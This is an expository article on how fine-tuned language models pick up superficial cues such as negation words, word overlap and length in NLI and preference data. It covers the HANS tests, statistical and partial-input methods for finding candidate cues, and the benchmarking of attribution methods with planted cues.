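# Identifying the superficial cues that fine-tuned language models use

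## What a superficial cue is and how fine-tuning teaches it

A superficial cue, or shortcut, is a feature of a text that predicts the right label in a model's training data but is not what the task's designers want to measure. A standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). The premise "The clinic is open every day of the year" entails the hypothesis "The clinic never closes for a whole day". A model that relies on the word "never" will still answer "contradiction", because most hypotheses containing "never" in its training data were contradictions.

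Models pick up such habits in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model on data for a particular task or behaviour. For NLI the data have usually come from MNLI (short for MultiNLI), about 393,000 sentence pairs from several genres of English, each with one of the three labels. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step so that the correct label of each pair becomes more probable. Any feature that lowers the error helps, whether it settles the label or merely keeps company with it. (Which of several helpful features a model ends up using is a further matter, and depends partly on how easily it can extract each of them.)

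Ordinary testing does not catch this. Developers usually collect one body of examples and set part of it aside at random as the test set. The same habits of wording link "never" to contradiction in both parts, so a model that relies on the word scores well on both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on data from a different source. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer, and the network learned to use position. Test pictures with the same layout could not reveal this, but accuracy dropped to the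 level of guessing when the stars and moons moved to other corners.

Training examples made of text can also fit two rules equally well. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on 200 examples in which the first input was always two less than the answer and the second always two more. "Add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" both fit every example, but for the inputs 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. When the rules disagreed like this, the fine-tuned model's answers matched the first rule 65.3 percent of the time and the second 34.7 percent. More examples of the same kind would not have distinguished the rules, since each would fit both.

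### Present, represented, relied on

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the statistical side of the idea a compact form. A spurious correlation is a pair of a label y and an attribute a of the text for which, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

The formula means that knowing the text has the attribute changes the probability of the label. For "never" and contradiction in MNLI, they report an odds ratio of 2.86, so the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. With three equally common labels, that raises the chance of contradiction from one in three to nearly 59 percent. The formula also covers correlations that aren't spurious, such as the one between "dreadful" and negative film reviews, which a sentiment classifier ought to use. Calling a correlation spurious requires a judgement about the task, which counting words can't provide.

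If the inequality holds, the cue is present in the data, but a model trained on that data may not represent the cue or rely on it. A model represents a cue if someone with access to its activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text) could tell from them whether the cue is there. It relies on a cue if the presence or absence of the cue changes its output. A model can represent a cue without relying on it, and only reliance produces the wrong answer about the clinic.

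A model cannot learn a cue from its training data if its architecture discards the information that the cue depends on. The NLI models tested in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) include one that ignores word order. That model could not learn a cue based only on word order, even if the cue predicted every label in MNLI.

More subtly, a model can represent a feature without relying on it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which are hard to pass without telling subjects from objects. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, it judged that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails "The lawyer saw the doctor", and it got every pair of this kind wrong. McCoy and colleagues think that fine-tuning on a comparatively small corpus probably did not erase what BERT knew about subjects and objects. They think it more likely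 that the MNLI pairs did not make clear how that knowledge bears on inference. The unused feature here is legitimate, but the same reasoning applies to superficial cues. Being able to read a cue from a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it.

A cue can correlate strongly with a label in the data without the model relying on it. In MNLI, the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis has an odds ratio of 10.01, far above that of "never" alone. Ravuru and Srivastava found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and about ten times its pre-training text, relies on this combination. Of the ten MNLI cues they examined, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were fine-tuned on the same pairs. A list of cues found for one model therefore has to be checked again for another.

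### How annotators write cues into the data

The link between "never" and contradiction is a by-product of how MNLI and its predecessor SNLI were written. Crowd workers read a premise (in SNLI, an image caption) and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely not true (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that workers who do this repeatedly fall back on simple strategies. They write an entailment by making the premise vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal and three people become "at least" some number of people. They write a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose or cause that the premise leaves open, and a contradiction by adding a negation, which is the quickest way to produce one. For example, one SNLI premise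 describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. Its contradiction reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and its neutral hypothesis is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family.

Some of these recipes seem to come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" were then among the words most typical of entailment in the whole data set. The guidelines' neutral example included a purpose clause, with puppies running "to catch a stick".

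Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer, probably because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise. The same habit would explain why 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

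Each of these cues is weak or rare on its own. Of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradiction in MNLI, none occurs in more than 7.6 percent of the contradictions. Together, though, the cues let a simple classifier that never sees the premise label 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MNLI correctly, where always giving the most common label would get about 35 percent. The individual examples, including the bamboo seller's contradiction, are labeled correctly. The problem is that some words appear disproportionately often with one label, which is hard to fix afterward. If one deletes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those.

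### HANS

These counts describe the data. To find out what fine-tuned models do, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which a model must fail if it answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They had good reason to expect this habit, because in the MNLI training set they counted 2,158 pairs with full word overlap that were labeled entailment and only 261 that were not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with another cue.

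HANS distinguishes a loose version of the habit from two stricter ones. For each version, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which the habit gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model could not find the answer by rejecting absurd hypotheses, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. The table gives BERT's accuracy, for which chance is 50 percent because HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed".

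| Habit | A pair on which it misleads | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

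The same BERT model scored 84 percent on the MNLI test set. McCoy and colleagues also tested three older models, which did about as badly as BERT on HANS or worse.

Nearly all of BERT's errors on HANS were on non-entailed pairs, and difficulty alone does not explain this. Crowd workers did find HANS somewhat hard, getting 76 percent of a sample right, well below the 92 percent that an earlier study had measured on MNLI. But they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed pairs (77 percent), and linguists who did not know HANS reached 97 percent.

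The training data mattered more than the architecture. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8 percent of its size, BERT scored 100 percent on all six parts of HANS. However, part of this improvement came from a new superficial cue. In one run, the researchers left the entailed passives ("The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors") out of the training data but kept the non-entailed ones. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

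### After BERT

Larger models, RoBERTa and longer fine-tuning all improve on BERT's original result on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy on the whole of HANS of 62.5 percent for BERT-base, 71.4 for BERT-large, 74.1 for RoBERTa-base and 77.1 for RoBERTa-large. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50. BERT-base did better than the 53.8 percent of the original experiment because it was fine-tuned for longer. Accuracy on MNLI stopped rising after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levels off therefore leaves a model that still relies heavily on word overlap. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) also found that large versions generalized from MNLI to HANS better than base versions, and that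 RoBERTa-base did so more consistently than BERT-large.

The improvement comes from better pre-training, which made the models better at learning from a handful of counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest word overlap from MNLI, the HANS scores of most pre-trained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. Models still rely on the cue when counterexamples are missing. On a second test, with question pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, RoBERTa-base scored only 42.6 percent, compared with 91.5 percent on ordinary question pairs.

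Newer models still have this problem. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small subset of MNLI. Both reached 92 to 93 percent on MNLI and at least 99 percent on the entailed half of HANS. On the non-entailed half they scored 39.2 and 45.1 percent, far above BERT but below the 50 percent expected from guessing. These scores are not directly comparable with RoBERTa's, because RoBERTa was fine-tuned on all of MNLI and a small subset contains few counterexamples.

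Language models can use superficial cues even without fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave NLI questions to eight large language models without any task-specific training. To rule out that the models had seen the questions before, they tested them on new ones, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid its best-known cues. With all the nouns deleted, the models kept 50 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style questions and 37 to 57 percent on the others. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which also removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the questions written to avoid the cues. The exact figures call for caution because the new set is small, a single volunteer checked most items, and the hypotheses written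 to avoid the cues are longer, but the direction of the difference in each test was the same for every model.

When the text was left intact, though, the models got 93 to 98 percent of the cue-free items right. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. This is a sound rule for reading benchmarks, but it can suggest that a model has either the ability or the shortcut. These models can draw the inference and also benefit from the cue when it is present, and a high score on MNLI is compatible with both.

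### The cues documented so far

NLI has been studied most, but researchers have found superficial cues wherever they have looked. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains an explicit rating. The table lists the main types of cue and how strong the evidence is for each, since for some of them nobody has shown more than a correlation in the data.

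| Type | Cue and the label it goes with | How far the evidence goes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | "never" or "no" in the hypothesis: contradiction | BERT relies on it | Ravuru and Srivastava |
| Word overlap | hypothesis repeats the premise's words: entailment | BERT and RoBERTa rely on it | Ravuru and Srivastava |
| Length | longer hypothesis: neutral | BERT and RoBERTa rely on it | Ravuru and Srivastava |
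| Explicit ratings | "7 / 10" or "3 out of 10" in a film review: positive or negative | BERT relies on it | Bastings and colleagues |
| Identity terms | a comment names a demographic group: toxic | BERT and RoBERTa rely on it | Ravuru and Srivastava |
| Names | "eastwood" in a film review: a sentiment label | suspected | Bastings and colleagues |
| Formatting | headers and list items in a chatbot's answer: whether people prefer it | present in preference data | Ravuru and Srivastava |

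We have no reason to think this list is nearly complete. Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone can adequately describe the full range of possible shortcuts, and new ones that work are easy to invent. For example, Gao and colleagues edited medical case descriptions to include an early sentence suggesting a diagnosis, which added no clinical evidence. The suggestion was right in 70 percent of the training cases that contained it. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8 percent of cases correctly without a suggestion and 37.0 percent when the suggestion was misleading. Checking for negation words or length thresholds would not have revealed this cue.

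McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they already suspected that models relied on word overlap. Someone who has just fine-tuned a model on a company's support tickets has no such suspicion, and many features of the tickets might correlate with the labels. A method for finding cues therefore has to begin by working out what to look for.

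## Finding candidate cues in the training data

The easiest way to start is to count how often each feature occurs with each label in the training data. This requires no access to the model and produces a list of candidate cues, which are features that a model fine-tuned on those data could have learned to use.

### Counting words against labels

Suppose a data set has 3,000 examples, of which 1,000 are contradictions. A certain word occurs in 300 examples, and 180 of those are contradictions.

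| Invented counts | Contradiction | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Without the word | 820 | 1,880 | 2,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of contradiction with the word by the odds without it. That gives (180/120) / (820/1,880), or about 3.4, where 1 would mean no association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

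PMI(word, label) = log₂ [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))].

A third of all examples are contradictions, so a word unrelated to the label would have about 100 contradictions among its 300 examples and a PMI of zero. This word has 180, so its PMI is log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 bits.

Both measures overrate rare words. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has an infinite odds ratio and a PMI of log₂(3), the highest possible here, so a typo can outrank "never". Gururangan and colleagues avoided this by adding 100 to each word's raw count under every label. With three labels, the invented word then goes from 180 contradictions in 300 examples to 280 in 600, or 47%, which still stands out. The typo goes from 1 in 1 to 101 in 301, barely more than a third.

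*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) leaves out words that occur fewer than five times. Its list for contradiction in SNLI includes "Nobody", which occurs 52 times, always in contradiction examples. It also includes "sleeping" (88 percent of its 108 occurrences are in contradiction examples) and "cat" (84 percent of 49). Three of the top ten words are forms of "sleep". SNLI's premises describe photos of people doing things, so an easy way to contradict one is to say that the person is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues attribute "cat" to the many photos of dogs.

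### Thousands of tests at once

A significance test deals with rare words in a more principled way. In *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), the test statistic for a word that occurs n times is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the share of its occurrences that have a given label and p₀ is the share expected by chance, one third in SNLI. The invented word has a z of 9.8, and the typo only 1.4.

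SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, so at a significance level of 1 percent, about 280 would pass the test by chance even if no word were related to any label. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A word then needs a z-statistic of about 5 to pass. A word that occurs 300 times passes if at least about 47 percent of its occurrences share a label, and one that occurs 10,000 times passes at about 36 percent.

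Ranking by z-value brings in very common words that lean only slightly toward a label, which a PMI ranking places far lower. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest z-values for the neutral label. To see whether such words affect a model, the researchers gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. On average, words with a high z raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with a low z. For RoBERTa on a smaller NLI data set, the difference was only 2 points. Because a single-word input is very different from the training data, these figures are at best a rough guide to a word's effect in a sentence.

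Collecting more data does not remove the correlations. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of biased writing for a task with two labels. Whenever a certain word comes up with the first label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws another. The word then has the second label in 1/(2 − r) of its examples, however many there are. If r is 0.1, that share is 52.6 percent. After 300 occurrences, the z-score against an even split is only 0.9, too small to notice, but after 10,000 it is 5.3.

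In a large data set, then, a word can pass the test and still be a very weak cue, so the odds ratio remains useful as a measure of strength. Ravuru and Srivastava require a minimum odds ratio as well as a significant result, and then repeat the test on held-out examples. They also use a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false finds among the features that pass. (Gardner and colleagues regard every such single-word correlation as spurious, but the test works equally well for someone who wants to judge the words one by one.)

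### What single words miss

Many cues are features other than words, such as length or the number of items in a list. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of better and worse chatbot answers, most of the features they found were length thresholds or counts of list items and formatting marks. A table like the one above can include such features only if someone thinks to measure them.

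Cues that depend on the relation between two texts are even harder to find. A list of words can't include word overlap, the cue that HANS was built around. One could count pairs of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis, but 28,000 words make 784 million pairs. For a cue that goes with contradiction 60 percent of the time, the stricter correction only raises the number of occurrences needed to pass from about 77 for a single word to about 140 for a pair, but most pairs never occur that often.

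### Training a classifier on half the input

A partial-input baseline uses a classifier to find features. The researcher trains and tests a new model on only one part of each input, usually the hypothesis. If the model is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, that part must contain information about the labels. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Data set | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
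|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier whose only features were words and pairs of neighboring words. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that processes the words in order, but it scored only two points higher on SNLI, so most of the signal these models can use seems to lie in the words themselves.

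Word counts don't reveal the cues in every data set. Poliak and colleagues tried a hypothesis-only baseline on ten data sets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. One of the six, FN+, has few words that point strongly to a label. Its creators had made hypotheses by automatically replacing words in the premise, and bad replacements produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The researchers checked samples of 50 by hand. Of the hypotheses that the model correctly labeled "entailed", 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it correctly labeled "not entailed". The model had apparently learned to spot bad grammar. People had to read the examples to discover this, because the baseline yields only an accuracy.

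High accuracy can also come from knowledge of the world. On a data set with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", the hypothesis-only baseline reached 86.6 percent, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from the other biases because knowing that campaigns are not sentient is part of understanding language.

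### Two inferences from a baseline

A data set may still contain superficial cues when one of these baselines fails, and models trained on the full input may still use the premise when the baseline succeeds, though people have concluded otherwise in both cases.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, refuted the first with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they copied every example three times, once for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can only guess, while a model that also sees the premise can read off the answer. A premise-only baseline would catch this trick, so the second version hides the label in two code words, one added to each sentence:

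| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither sentence alone predicts the label. The two baselines given only one sentence therefore perform at chance, even though a model given both sentences can solve the data set without understanding them.

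Feng and colleagues found cues in the original SNLI that are similar to code words planted in artificial data. A BERT classifier reached 88.3 percent accuracy with the full input and 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the classifier correctly predicted "contradiction", though a person would not consider the word "camera" grounds for that label. The most similar training examples with "camera" were about children smiling at one.

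The second inference looks more plausible. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which their baseline got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that gave the same answers as the baseline would have scored zero on the hard part. The baseline is also a different model, and it had to learn from the hypothesis because it was given nothing else.

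In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model given the full input ignores the premise. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label. One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise the girl is walking an ox through a green field, and in the edited one it carries her through the Sahara. The set had 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes, and a second person labeled them without seeing the intended answer. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, which had scored 91 percent on the ordinary SNLI test.

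| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The word-based classifier got only 16 percent of the edited examples right, so the edits had not just introduced new give-away words. RoBERTa also got 75 to 76 percent on another 300 edited examples from a related task, judging whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. It clearly uses the premise, though the 42 percent is a large exception. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long and full of added detail, and the model may well have kept treating that as a sign of "neutral" even after the new premise supplied the detail.

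A small gap between the two kinds of model doesn't prove that a model ignores the premise, either. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark of questions that people had written to fool the models of the time. In its second and third rounds, RoBERTa fine-tuned on the benchmark scored about 43 percent, and a hypothesis-only version scored 42 to 43. But the same RoBERTa scored about 86 percent on MNLI, where the hypothesis-only version scored 52 to 55, so it had learned to use premises, and the adversarial questions were too hard for it.

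In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced hand-editing with an automatic method. They take examples that a model labels "entailment" or "contradiction" and swap in the premise of another, randomly chosen example. The right answer is then almost always "neutral", which they confirmed by checking 50 examples from each data set. A model that still gives its original answer has probably relied on the hypothesis. Leaving the premise blank would be simpler, but a model might react oddly to the blank because it never saw one in training. Across ten data sets, they found that reliance on one part of the input depends mainly on the data. This qualifies Srikanth and Rudinger's result, which rests on one model and two data sets.

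A model can pass the swap test and still rely on superficial cues. For example, it would pass if it predicted "neutral" whenever the two sentences shared no words, which is close to the heuristic that HANS exposed.

### Describing the differences in words

Language models can also propose candidate cues in plain language. One early approach was to show a model examples with different labels and ask what set them apart, but it could handle only a few examples at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a whole data set. It starts by converting each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained on these embeddings, then rewrites each one as a combination of a few features from a larger learned dictionary. A regression picks the features that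 best predict the label. For each chosen feature, GPT-4o reads texts that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly, and describes how they differ.

The description is only useful if it fits the feature. Movva and colleagues measure how well a feature separates the labels by the difference in the label's frequency with and without it, which for the invented word is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. They prove that the description's separation can fall short of the feature's by at most

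(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(no feature), P(no description)),

where precision and recall measure how well the texts that fit the description match those that activate the feature. If both are 90 percent and the feature occurs in a tenth of the texts, the most one can lose is 0.11, so the description would still separate the labels by at least 0.19.

The researchers tested the method on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, using 20 descriptions for each. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 descriptions predicted the label significantly after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. An earlier study of the speeches had found that the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats. The method's corresponding description is that the speaker criticizes oil companies, which a phrase count can't capture. In a longer run on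 the speeches, 28 of 33 significant descriptions remained predictive after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases like "oil companies".

A method that generates features this freely makes the multiple-testing problem worse, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that it must be paired with tests designed for large numbers of features. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes one safeguard for comparing two sets of texts. One language model describes how the sets differ. A second model is given that description and a new text, but not the text's source, and scores which set the text belongs to. A description counts as a finding only if it significantly helps the second model identify the right set, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

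For fine-tuned chatbots, the most relevant data are pairs of answers with a record of which one people preferred. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, which score answers to help train other models. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied the sparse autoencoder method to the difference between the two answers in seven such data sets. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning, and refusals were associated with a 31-point lower chance. These figures control for length, because otherwise features that correlate with length would show up as preferences.

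In another of the data sets, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost far more often. The annotators' politics probably don't explain this, since most of them leaned center or left. The examples suggest that the answers lost because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, even where it is relevant.

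The researchers left out mathematics and coding questions because embeddings probably do not record whether an answer is correct. The method would also miss any other feature absent from the embeddings, and the features it does find are only correlations. For refusals, however, the researchers also tested the effect of changing the data. They trained one reward model on the original LMArena votes, and others after reversing votes on pairs in which one answer refused and the other was often unsafe. Reversing 1,000 votes raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench2 from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. Those votes had clearly influenced the first model, but the researchers had to train again to show this.

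## Tracing predictions to input words and training examples

Statistics of the training data show which cues a model could have learned. Attribution methods can help find the ones it did learn, without retraining it, by scoring how much each input word or training example contributed to a prediction. If a film-review classifier relies on a director's name, the name should be among the highest-scoring words.

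### Four ways to score a word

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and f the score the model gives a label. The gradient ∇ᵢf lists how fast f changes as each number in xᵢ changes slightly. Three of the four common methods turn this gradient into a single score per token.

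| Method | Score of token i |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | square root of the sum of the squared entries of ∇ᵢf |
| Gradient times input | ∇ᵢf · xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (average of ∇ᵢf on the straight line from b to x) · (xᵢ − bᵢ), where b is a baseline input |
| LIME | weight of token i in a linear model that imitates f on copies of the text with random tokens masked |

The gradient norm is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token counts for or against the label. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results, which can give a negative score.

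Integrated gradients addresses a weakness of both methods. When a model is already confident, small changes may hardly affect its output, even changes to the word that determined the prediction. Suppose the output f equals a single number x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient between a baseline of 0 and x = 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to get 1, the whole difference in output. The baseline is supposed to represent missing information, and researchers have used a vector of zeros or the embedding of a mask token. LIME doesn't need gradients, only the model's outputs for many altered copies of the text.

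These methods can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Suppose token A has the gradient (3, −4) and the embedding (1, 2), while token B has (1, 1) for both. A scores 5 and B about 1.4 by gradient norm, but A scores 3 − 8 = −5 and B scores 2 by gradient times input. Both calculations are correct, since the output can be very sensitive to a token that currently counts against the label. Bastings and colleagues show a real case, the name "eastwood" in a film review classified by BERT. Gradient norm ranks it highest, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model relies on names can't tell from these rankings whether it does.

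### Planting a cue to test the methods

To find out which method to believe, Bastings and colleagues plant a cue, so that they know the right answer. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of cue.
2. Copy some examples from a real data set, insert the cue at random positions, and give each copy the label that the cue dictates. Add these to the original data, and make a test set in which every example contains the cue.
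3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
4. Check that the first model relies on the cue.
5. Let each attribution method rank the tokens in the test examples.
6. Count how often the cue's tokens come out on top.

The researchers used three types of cue, all made of tokens that did not otherwise occur in the data. In the simplest, a single token indicates the label. In the "token in context" type, that token indicates the label only if a second token is also present. In the "ordered pair" type, the same two tokens always appear and their order determines the label. The last two types resemble the "3 out of 10" of film reviews, where the "3" means nothing by itself. For these, the researchers also added individual cue tokens to ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be a reliable cue.

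The check in step 4 makes the test convincing. Models trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy on the cue test sets, while models trained on the original data reached 50 percent, which is chance. Only the cue predicted the labels in those test sets, so the models trained on the mixed data must have used it.

The main measure is precision at k. If the cue has k tokens, this is the share of the method's top k tokens that belong to the cue, averaged over the test examples. The table shows the range over nine settings (three data sets, each with three types of cue) for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time.

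| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

On BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, though some researchers had considered it too crude because it has no sign. On the LSTM, its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 in all six settings with a two-token cue, which suggests that it often found one token and missed the other. In one of those settings, a reader would have had to go 26 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both. Gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on the LSTM for all three data sets when the cue was a single token, but only 0.35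 in one of the two-token settings.

Small implementation details also affect the results. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm ruined the best method for BERT, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel out. With a single-token cue in long film reviews, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 on BERT when the baseline was the mask token, 0.59 when it was a list of zeros and 0.28 when it was the padding token. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. A developer who wants to use attribution on another kind of model would have to repeat the test on it.

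### What a planted cue proves

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, recommends testing them with planted cues because it is then known what the model relies on. The usual alternative is to compare the words a method highlights with the words people mark as evidence, but human judgments can't establish what the model relies on. If it relies on a superficial cue, a faithful method should highlight words that no person would mark.

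A method has failed if it misses a planted cue that the model demonstrably uses. Success is harder to interpret, because planted cues are unusually easy to find. They consist of one or two tokens, determine the label completely and have no other meaning. A natural cue such as "never" in MNLI predicts contradiction only some of the time and often matters to the right answer, so a high score for it could mean that the model has understood the sentence.

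Word overlap is even harder to identify, because it doesn't depend on any single word. If the hypothesis contains only words from the premise, highlights on any of them are consistent with the model relying on overlap or using the sentences' meaning. Bastings and colleagues limit their claims to cues made of particular words, partly because they doubt that people could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

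### Tests on larger models

These methods are harder to apply to today's chatbots than to classifiers, which produce a single score. A chatbot writes its answer token by token, so the gradients have to be computed at every step. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), noise can build up across these steps. Methods that mask or delete words have a different problem, because the altered text may be unlike anything the model has seen.

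Recent tests on these models often use no planted cue. They mask the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output suffers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Integrated gradients scored 61.6 on a reading-comprehension task but only 11.1 on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. Gradient times input scored 29.2 and 1.7 on the same tasks. In a similar test on hate speech, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients tends to pick out a few openly toxic words and overlook others that matter in context. Both papers propose a rival method, so weaknesses in existing methods help their case. Still, many superficial cues, such as a general tone or style, are also spread over a text. Masking tests can't show whether a method would find these cues, because nobody knows which cues the model uses.

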